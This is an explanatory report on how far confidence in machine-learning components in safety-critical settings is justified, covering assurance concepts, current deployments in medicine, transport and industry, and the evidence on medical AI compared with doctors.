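# Machine learning in safety-critical healthcare, transport and defence, and when confidence in it is justified

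## What does justified confidence in a machine-learning component mean?

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of a programmer writing the rules. Hospitals use it to help read scans, taxi companies use it to operate driverless cars, and armed forces have built it into military systems. An error in any of these settings can injure or kill someone, so hospitals, regulators and passengers need a way to decide how far to rely on it. Most of the vocabulary for that decision comes from engineers who have spent decades certifying aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

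### A stop-sign detector

A machine-learning component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour is learned from data instead of written as rules. It consists of a model, which is the mathematical function produced by the learning, and the hardware and supporting software that run it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of software that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. A camera delivers a stream of frames, each holding about six million numbers. The detector draws a box around every object in the frame and gives each box a label, such as car, pedestrian or stop sign. Other software combines the boxes with data from other sensors, keeps a running list of what is around the car, and decides whether to brake.

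The detector learns from a large collection of road images that people have labelled by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is close to the labels. Each training example pairs an image x with a label y = f(x), where f is an unknown true function, and training produces a function h that approximates f. The developers hope that h also works on images outside the training set.

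A role is safety-critical when failure in it can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. The detector has such a role because a missed sign can send the car into a junction at speed. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, so a car entering a junction without stopping is a hazard even though the junction may be empty. Nancy Leveson, who had worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, insisted in a column for Communications of the ACM that a hazard is a state of the whole system. Software only sends bits, and showing that each part is safe in isolation does not show that the system is safe. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reported that US regulators were investigating Waymo's driverless taxis, which had reportedly kept passing stopped school buses after a software update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Driving past a stopped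 school bus is a hazard whichever part of the car is at fault, whether the software that finds the sign or the software that decides what to do about it.

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a system or component must do to keep a hazard acceptably rare. "The car shall notice stop signs" is too vague to test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, criticizes "detect a pedestrian in the road" for the same reason. A usable version must specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant and how hidden a pedestrian the software must be able to detect, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something dangerous. Paterson and colleagues write requirements at this level of detail for stop signs, including the share of video frames in which the detector must find the sign.

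### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is how often the component's output is right, normally measured on test images with known answers. Reliability is how rarely it fails in use. The two can differ widely even when the component stays the same.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why, with a sign detector for taxiing aircraft as the example. A trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same frame produces the same answer every time, right or wrong. It does not fail at random, as a worn brake hose might. What varies is the supply of inputs. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as

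Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, 1(x) equals 1 for the inputs that the model gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and Pr(x) is how often each input turns up. Half of that expression describes the model and the other half describes the world. Take some invented figures. A detector misses one sign in 1,000 when the sign is in plain view and one in 10 when leaves cover half of it. On roads where 1 per cent of signs are overgrown, it misses about 0.2 per cent of all signs. On roads where 20 per cent are overgrown, the same detector misses about 2.1 per cent, ten times as many.

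Safety is a further question, which depends on whether failures lead to harm in the particular system and place. Pai's aircraft detector looks for No Entry signs and alerts the crew as the aircraft approaches one. The safety assessment rates loss of that alert as minor and allows it once in a thousand flight hours, because the pilots already watch for the signs and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers car systems that read speed limits and warn the driver. They must give the correct limit over at least 90 per cent of the distance in a road test. The regulation allows errors over the rest, even with undamaged signs and clear weather, because the driver is "always responsible" for obeying the rules.

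If a stop-sign reader of that quality misses a sign in a car with an attentive driver, the driver can brake in time, but in a driverless taxi the same miss can kill someone crossing the junction. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that the level of confidence required should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, since automation makes a person less likely to notice the problem and step in. Shaw also warns that successful products tend to take on new duties, so a component that was good enough as an aid can end up in a job that demands more than it can reliably do.

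Harm can also occur when no component fails. The navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe there, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Leveson uses this case to argue that software is not safe or unsafe by itself, and argues more generally that reliability cannot stand in for safety. This applies even to a sign detector, although finding signs is most of its job. A detector that reported a stop sign in every frame would never miss one, but the car would keep braking in front of the traffic behind it.

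### Why checking against a specification breaks down

Engineers develop conventional software by refining a written specification into a design, and the design into code. A reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to the requirement it serves. DO-178C, aviation's software standard, relies on this tracing. Pai notes that aviation guidelines set target failure rates for hardware but deliberately set none for software. Instead, they call for a more rigorous software development process as the consequences of failure grow.

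A car's conventional code may well contain a line that amounts to "if there is a stop sign ahead, brake", but no line in the detector defines what a stop sign is. The developers supplied pictures instead of writing down what one looks like at dusk, in rain or with a sticker on it. Burton describes the training data as standing in for a detailed specification of safe behaviour. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, explains how this affects tracing requirements to code: the nearest things to source code are the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither.

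The same paper is wrong to also blame non-determinism for a detector of this kind. It argues that a neural network may give different outputs for the same input, but a frozen network gives the same output each time, as Pai's account makes clear. The problem is that a reviewer who sees a correct answer on one image has no firm ground for expecting a correct answer on a slightly different one.

Security certification faces the same difficulty. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators check products against a list of permitted settings and versions. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, points out that there is no such list for a learned component, because its characteristic failures are "discovered rather than specified". It remains an open question what a requirement for a classifier should state.

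Burton's way out is to stop trying to specify the right output for every input and to write a contract instead:

for every input i, if A(i) then G(i, M(i))

A stands for assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the system's output, and G for a guarantee that the output must meet. For the stop-sign detector, A might be that the lens is clean and the sign has the standard design, and G might be that the detector reports the sign close to its true position. The contract is exact, but engineers can't check it on every possible frame, so they have to infer from a sample whether it holds. Burton concedes that they never fully know how often each kind of input occurs on real roads, so any failure rate they measure is an approximation.

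Conventional checking was never sufficient either. Shaw retells an old case in which a chemical reactor's control computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought of the values in their software, such as the valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the reactor overheated. Conventional checking can also miss faults in data. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems. CrowdStrike first explained, in Shaw's paraphrase, that the code had passed validation in February and only data had changed since.

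Leveson reports that, of the hundreds of software-related accidents encountered in 40 years of work, none came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This may be partly because reviewers catch implementation errors before they cause accidents. Still, if most dangerous mistakes are requirements that nobody thought to specify, then with a learned component those gaps move into the choice of training images, where they are much harder to spot than in a document.

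### The parts of justified confidence

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It does not define justified confidence separately, but the accompanying text ties it to valid arguments and evidence, and adds that people need stronger grounds the more they depend on a system. In plain terms, justified confidence is a degree of belief in a safety claim that matches the evidence and argument for it. The degree can be low, and the claim can be unwelcome. For example, an engineer with good evidence that a detector fails in snow has justified confidence that it does.

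The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement about a defined property under stated conditions, so "the detector is safe" is not enough. For the car, the claim might be that in this city, in daylight and without snow, it misses stop signs no more often than a careful and competent driver. Those conditions are the context, and the claim has no support outside them. Evidence is the data that bears on the claim, such as results on images that the developers kept out of training. The argument must justify applying those results to the city's streets. A safety case is a document that sets all this out. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

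Justified confidence also depends on searching for reasons the claim could be false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming assurance cases, calls these reasons defeaters and asks those who write the cases to search for them systematically and record their replies. A rebutting defeater challenges the claim itself, as a recording of the car repeatedly running stop signs on a clear day would. An undercutting defeater challenges the support for the claim, as would the discovery that the test images all came from the same few streets as the training images. Developers naturally look for signs that their system works, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents the search for defeaters as a remedy for that bias.

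*Assurance 2.0* also recommends that the reasoning be mostly deductive, with inductive steps only where they are absolutely necessary. A learned component requires at least one inductive step, from tested frames to untested ones. An author can give this step a deductive form by adding a premise, "the test images represent the roads of this city". Adding the premise does not reduce the doubt, but it is worth doing because it puts the doubt into one sentence that a reviewer can challenge.

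A single confidence score tends to hide the doubt again. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such scores to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends that authors record their reasons for dismissing a defeater. Leveson would give no weight to probabilistic safety estimates, because she found that virtually every system in the accident reports had one showing that the accident would not happen. That position seems too strong for learned components, where a measured failure rate is often the most direct evidence available, but her finding is a good reason to reject a number presented without a supporting argument.

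Users' trust differs from justified confidence because it is a feeling that grows with familiarity, whether or not the evidence does. A driver whose car has recognised 500 stop signs in a row will probably trust it, yet a detector that misses one sign in 500 on average has a better than one-in-three chance of producing that run. Trust can also make errors more dangerous, because a driver who trusts the car may stop watching the road and no longer catch the signs it misses. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers who rely on a human backup to allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with a machine's output.

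Most of the evidence about a learned component comes from development, when engineers collect data, train the model and test it. Deployment begins when the component runs in the real system on live input. Paterson and colleagues make a separate argument for each stage, since a model that passes tests on stored images must still work with a particular camera in a particular car. The gap between the stages is narrowest in a closed environment, where engineers can list the possible situations beforehand. A camera checking bottles on a factory line under fixed lighting comes close to this. A public road is an open-world environment, where nobody can list every situation. Developers reduce the range of situations by restricting the car to certain operating conditions (in driving, the "operational design domain"), such as one city in dry weather. But a dry city street still has advertising boards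 that a detector can mistake for stop signs, and conditions keep changing after release. The scope of the 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary excludes the assurance of services in ongoing operation, which would include any fleet of driverless taxis.

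## Where is machine learning already used in roles where failure can cause harm?

In most documented uses, as of late 2026, a machine-learning component advises a person, who decides what to do. In a smaller group, the component acts while someone watches and can step in. In a few uses it acts alone, and nobody checks each decision before it takes effect. These roles are found across industries, and they determine who can catch a mistake.

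### Advice to a person

Medicine has the best public record of machine learning use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The latest update was on 4 September (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026), and *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the same total for that version. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

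Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries, or 76 per cent. Cardiology follows with 154 and neurology with 76. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* summarises a study covering the years to 2025, which found nine devices in pathology and none in psychiatry. Scans suit machine learning because hospitals already store them digitally, with a radiologist's report attached to each. Typical products outline a suspected tumour, measure an organ, or move a scan with a possible brain bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue. Europe has a similar market. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* reports that a register filled in by vendors listed 222 radiology products in August 2024, up from 100 three years earlier.

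Software that only advises doctors can still cause harm. If software that prioritises scans misses a bleed, the scan stays further down the queue. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye practice that used software to sort patients with macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age, by their risk of getting worse. The practice saw low-risk patients less often and cut its visits by 12 per cent. The high-risk group included 87 per cent of the cases that progressed to the severe "wet" form, but some patients in the other 13 per cent may have waited longer for an appointment because of the software.

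Almost no FDA-authorised devices use language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) could identify no authorised device using generative AI by June, and Mesko found none in September. However, IntuitionLabs lists a 2026 clearance for a scan-sorting product from Aidoc that runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model adapted to a task. In August the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI.

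US hospitals use language models for some tasks without medical device authorization, because US law excludes much health software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, patient records and some decision support for clinicians. Kaiser Permanente, a large US hospital and insurance group, announced in 2024 that it would offer software at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices to draft notes from recorded consultations. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft, but if they miss a wrong dose or an omitted allergy, the error goes into the record that the next clinician reads.

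In transport, the most widespread advisory system is probably the speed-limit reader described earlier, which European Union law has required in every new car since July 2024. Aviation, rail and shipping use machine learning in more limited ways, and much of their automation involves no learning. Conventional control software has landed airliners in fog for decades and runs driverless metros on closed tracks. The learned components in service mostly inform staff. The airline easyJet uses Airbus software that predicts which aircraft parts are about to fail. In 2023, Israel Railways ordered ten camera units that warn train drivers of obstacles ahead, and shipping companies have fitted lookout systems that point out other vessels to the officer on watch.

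Machine learning is also used in energy and emergency response. Britain's electricity system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output to help decide how much reserve generation to hold. California's fire agency uses software to scan images from more than 1,000 cameras for smoke, and its staff check each alert before sending crews.

### Action under supervision

Driver assistance is a common example of a component that acts under supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. Automatic emergency braking fits this category less well. The driver is nominally in charge, but the car brakes because the driver has not reacted, so nobody is likely to correct a false alarm in time.

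Software has controlled aircraft and ships in trials. In 2020 Airbus completed tests in which an airliner used cameras and image recognition to taxi, take off and land, with pilots on board. In 2022 a Japanese container ship sailed from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, with software navigating for most of the voyage and a crew ready to take over.

In medicine, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions since January 2026 through Doctronic, a company whose system relies on language models, in a pilot programme that is meant to move the system from close supervision to independence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in which an AI system legally takes part in such decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*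 (2026), a patient picks from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that the company checks a 10 per cent sample in the middle phase.

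Seven months into the programme, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still "in the loop". Nonalgorithmic, citing data that Doctronic gave the state, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. The "AI doctor" in news coverage of Utah was therefore a small service that physicians still supervised. However, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies and the involvement of two large health systems.

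### Action without a person checking

Very few medical devices give a result that no clinician reviews. The best known of them look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA authorised the first, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, in 2018. EyeArt followed in 2020, and *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* describes a third, AEYE-DS, which works with handheld cameras. A medical assistant photographs the retina, the software reports whether there is disease that needs a specialist, and the clinic gives the patient the result. Patients with a negative result come back in a year. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that a specialist may never see 85 to 90 per cent of the people screened, so a missed case can go untreated at least until the next screening.

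These devices have narrow autonomy. They look for one disease and decide who needs a referral, and a specialist makes the final diagnosis. They can't always give a result. Hanhart and colleagues cite studies in which 12 to 43 per cent of images were too poor to grade when staff did not use drops to widen the pupil, although in trials of AEYE-DS more than 99 per cent of patients got a result. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, but this figure doesn't show how many patients each clinic screens. The maker also accepts contractual liability for the device's errors, which is rare among suppliers of medical AI.

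Driverless taxis operate on a much larger scale. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service was open to the public in 14 cities in September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and in 15 metropolitan areas in October (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It is preparing services in another dozen US cities and in ten other countries. Remote staff can give a car guidance when it requests help, but they don't watch every car or drive the cars remotely.

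The number of cities is a misleading measure of how widely the cars have been tried. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver. The first three areas hold roughly two-thirds of the fleet, and none of them gets much snow. The national totals therefore greatly overstate the evidence on how the cars cope with a Denver winter.

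Ride counts leave out the miles that driverless cars travel empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. An empty car can still hit a cyclist, so miles are a better measure than rides of the risk the fleet could pose to other people.

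Among other operators, the Chinese company Baidu runs at a comparable scale, and reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Amazon's Zoox opened rides to the public in Las Vegas in 2025, in a vehicle with no steering wheel. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin that year with an employee in the passenger seat, so it initially counts as a supervised system in this report.

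In at least one clear case in industry, a machine-learning component has acted alone. In 2022, software from the Japanese firm Yokogawa controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days by adjusting its valves. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not managed the job. The plant's owner adopted the software permanently the following year.

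The table compares these uses. The failures listed are the worst that could plausibly follow from an error, whether or not one has occurred. Military uses have a single row because a later section covers them.

| Domain | Function | Who acts on the output | Worst credible failure | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Marks, measures or prioritises findings on scans | Radiologist | Late treatment of a stroke or cancer | 1,230 devices on the FDA list |
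| Retinal screening | Decides who needs a specialist | Clinic staff, without reviewing the image | Blindness after a missed case | Over 1,000 US clinics for one product, by its maker's count |
| Prescription renewal | Approves a repeat prescription or passes it to a clinician | Physician at first; later the system alone | Fatal drug interaction | Trial: 2,317 requests in nine months |
| Driverless taxis | Perceives the road and drives | The car | Death of a passenger or pedestrian | About 4,000 Waymo cars |
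| Driver assistance | Warns, brakes or steers | Driver, or the car under the driver's watch | Fatal crash while the driver is inattentive | Speed-limit warning in all new EU cars |
| Aviation | Predicts part failures; lands by camera | Maintenance staff; test pilots supervise landings | Loss of an aircraft | Maintenance in service; landing on trial |
| Rail | Spots obstacles on the track | Train driver | Collision or derailment | Small orders |
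| Shipping | Spots other vessels; navigates | Officer on watch | Collision with loss of life | Lookout aids in service; navigation on trial |
| Energy | Forecasts solar output | Control-room staff | Wide power cut | In service in Britain |
| Industrial plant | Sets valves on a distillation column | The control system | Fire or toxic release | In service at one Japanese plant |
| Emergency response | Detects smoke in camera images | Fire agency staff | Late response to a wildfire | Over 1,000 cameras in California |
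| Defence | Picks out possible targets in imagery | Analysts and commanders | Attack on civilians | In service; few public figures |

### Why organisations adopt it

Medical sources most often give a shortage of experts as the reason for using machine learning. Hanhart and colleagues report that screening for diabetic retinopathy can prevent 95 per cent of the vision loss it causes, but there are too few ophthalmologists to examine everyone with diabetes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) likewise lists clinician shortages and cost as the problems the state's pilot addresses. A shortage changes the standard for judging a device, because one that misses more than a specialist would can still save people's sight if the realistic alternative is no eye examination. But the shortage also means that often nobody nearby has the skill to notice when the device is wrong.

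Cost speeds the adoption of machine learning in some fields and slows it in others. A driverless taxi has no driver to pay, which is a large part of its commercial appeal. Hospitals, however, often have to pay for medical AI themselves. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that AI has changed how more than 90 per cent of US health systems handle images, but that adoption elsewhere is slow because insurers rarely pay for it directly. Rural clinics and those that serve poor patients often can't afford the staff training, computing and monitoring that the software requires, so the places with the greatest shortage of experts may be among the last to get it.

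Engineers use machine learning for other tasks because, as with the stop-sign detector, nobody can write down the rules. The operators in Japan could set the valves by judgement, although conventional control could not. The lack of a full specification makes a learned component hard to check, but it is also a reason for choosing one.

### Authorisation, use and benefit

The FDA's total counts permissions to sell devices, and it is incomplete. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it can miss devices described in other words. The agency also adds older devices later. IntuitionLabs found 691 devices on the list in October 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decisions up to the same date. Comparing old and new totals therefore gives a distorted picture of growth.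 The total can also omit devices covered by FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which lets selected manufacturers supply certain lower-risk devices for supervised outpatient care before the agency has authorised them for that use.

Permission to sell a product is also weak evidence that it is widely used. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the insurance claims of 16.0 million American adults for AI services billed between 2018 and 2023. They found 14,133 uses in the care of 8,272 patients, or about one person in 1,900. Use grew from 335 services in the first year to 6,939 in the last, but three-quarters of the total came from one kind of analysis, which estimates from a heart scan how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. These figures certainly undercount medical AI as a whole, since they leave out software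 that is built into a scanner or that a hospital runs without billing for it separately. They can be consistent with the claim that more than 90 per cent of health systems use AI in imaging, both because of these omissions and because a health system counts as a user if it has one product, however few patients that product reaches.

Evidence of benefit is scarcer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. Such a search can miss studies that don't name the product, and a tool that measures an organ on a scan may not need a mortality trial. Even so, three is very few, and most devices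 reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are equivalent to an existing one. The retinal devices have better evidence than most. In a randomised trial that Hanhart and colleagues cite, software screening in primary care raised the share of young people with diabetes who went on to see an eye specialist by 23 per cent over ordinary referral. This improved access to care, but we can't tell from the result how many of them kept sight they would otherwise have lost.

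## Does medical AI outperform doctors?

Few medical devices have been tested in studies of patient outcomes, so reports that AI outperforms doctors usually rely on other evidence. Many come from tests on stored records with known answers, and others from simulated cases. A few come from trials in ordinary care, which are much harder to run but much more informative.

### Stored scans

In a retrospective study, researchers run a finished model on old scans and compare its answers with those of doctors. In the most famous early example, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues tested Google's system on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the scan in Britain or 27 months in the United States.

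The system did better than the radiologists who had first read the scans. In the American data, it cut false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points. The reductions in the British data were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The American margin is probably larger partly because a single radiologist usually reads each scan there, whereas two do in Britain. The British figures compare the system with the first reader. Compared with the joint verdict of both British readers, the system was only "non-inferior", meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance.

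McKinney and colleagues also asked six radiologists to read 500 of the American scans, and the system beat all six. This design, called a reader study, gives people and software the same test, but it may exaggerate the software's advantage. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies that used a score called the area under the curve. The score is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. In reader studies of standard mammograms, AI averaged 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. When researchers instead used the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, AI and radiologists performed about equally well.

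At least part of the AI's lead seems to come from the test conditions. Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answer. They often work without the earlier scans they would normally have, and they see far more cancers than in a normal day's work.

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a review in the BMJ, examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared clinicians with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image-reading software. Only nine studies collected their data after the study had begun, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. The median study compared the software with just four experts. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, yet the abstracts of 61 reported that AI did at least as well as clinicians. Outsiders could rarely check these claims, because 95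 per cent of the studies did not make their data available and 93 per cent did not release their code.

The reviewers found only two published randomised trials and eight in progress. The evidence has improved since then, though mainly in a few fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and in colonoscopy, where software highlights growths in the bowel during the examination. Randomised trials have tested AI in both fields.

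Even a flawless retrospective study doesn't measure how radiologists respond to the AI's output. A mark on the screen may help them find a tumour they would have missed, or lead them to call back a healthy woman. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 report on the GEMINI study, notes that historical data provide little information about such effects, and that the gains depend on the product and on where it fits into the screening process. They can also depend on the hospital, since some models do worse at sites that weren't involved in their development.

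### Simulated patients

To reach a diagnosis, a doctor usually asks questions, orders tests and changes course as the results arrive. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal Science of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that works in this stepwise way. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians. On 325 more typical cases from emergency department records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent.

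*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second picks tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

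The "patient" is another language model, called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file. Each case opens with two or three sentences, and the gatekeeper reveals further findings only when the doctor or the system asks for them. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A third model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and four or more counts as correct.

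In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel using the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across the 2025 results, o3 alone was right in 78.6 per cent of cases at about $7,850 each, while a version of MAI-DxO built on it was right in 79.9 per cent at about $2,400 each. The panel greatly reduced spending on tests but was only slightly more accurate than the model alone.

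Nori and colleagues dealt with several obvious objections. They kept the 56 newest cases hidden until they had settled the method, and most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases, so it was probably not just remembering published answers. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found problems in only eight. Physicians also marked a sample of the diagnoses, and when they disagreed with the automatic marker, it had usually been too strict.

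The choice of doctors is a more serious problem. The 2025 version tested 21 physicians from the US and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, because the cases are online, or any other outside resource. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and got 19.9 per cent right. The best doctor got 41 per cent. In ordinary practice, a family doctor would refer patients like these to a specialist.

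The Science paper makes a fairer comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 22 per cent on the hard cases without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and online sources. The references added 14 percentage points, and consulting a colleague might well add more. But the study still compared MAI-DxO only with individual physicians, not with a team of specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital team would be the right standard for a system with such broad knowledge.

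Comparing AI with a specialist instead of generalists can change the result. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, compared doctors and language models on the same examination. The models matched or outperformed the doctors on factual questions, but on questions about particular patients the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 percentage points. One chief physician is a very small sample, and the task was narrow, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that outperforms generalists also outperforms specialists.

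Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. The physicians in the MAI-DxO study typed questions to a language model, which answered clearly and in clinical terms. They could not examine anyone, see that a patient looked grey, or notice that a relative kept correcting the story. Test results came back at once, and the tests carried no risk of harm. Every patient in the hard cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system wrongly diagnoses healthy people. The emergency cases are more ordinary, and the gap between machine and doctors is smaller there, about 34 points instead of 47. However, these cases came from admission records, which presumably exclude most people the hospital examined and sent home.

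Tests on real patient records avoid some of this artificiality. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in Science, in which OpenAI's o1 model beat physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including one that used 76 real emergency cases. The model was most useful early on, when doctors know least about the patient. epocrates still recommends using such models only to supplement a doctor's judgement until prospective studies have tested them.

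How well medical AI performs also depends on what is measured. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in JAMA Network Open in which models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss this weakness, which could be dangerous when a patient's second most likely illness is one that can kill quickly.

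A model that beats doctors may also fail to help them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which physicians with access to GPT-4 reasoned no better on written cases than physicians with their usual resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. A later trial found a modest improvement. Members of the public may not benefit either. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about being ill. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. They often left out important details or failed to pick up the model's correct suggestion. The models in the two studies that found no benefit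 are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high score for the model alone can't show how well people will do with it.

### Trials in ordinary care

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the first completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, with 53,043 in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the group given the standard Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the researchers could attribute a clear difference in results to how the scans were read.

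In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read each low-scoring scan and two read each high-scoring scan, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of scans went to one radiologist. The trial therefore compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and did not test the software alone against doctors.

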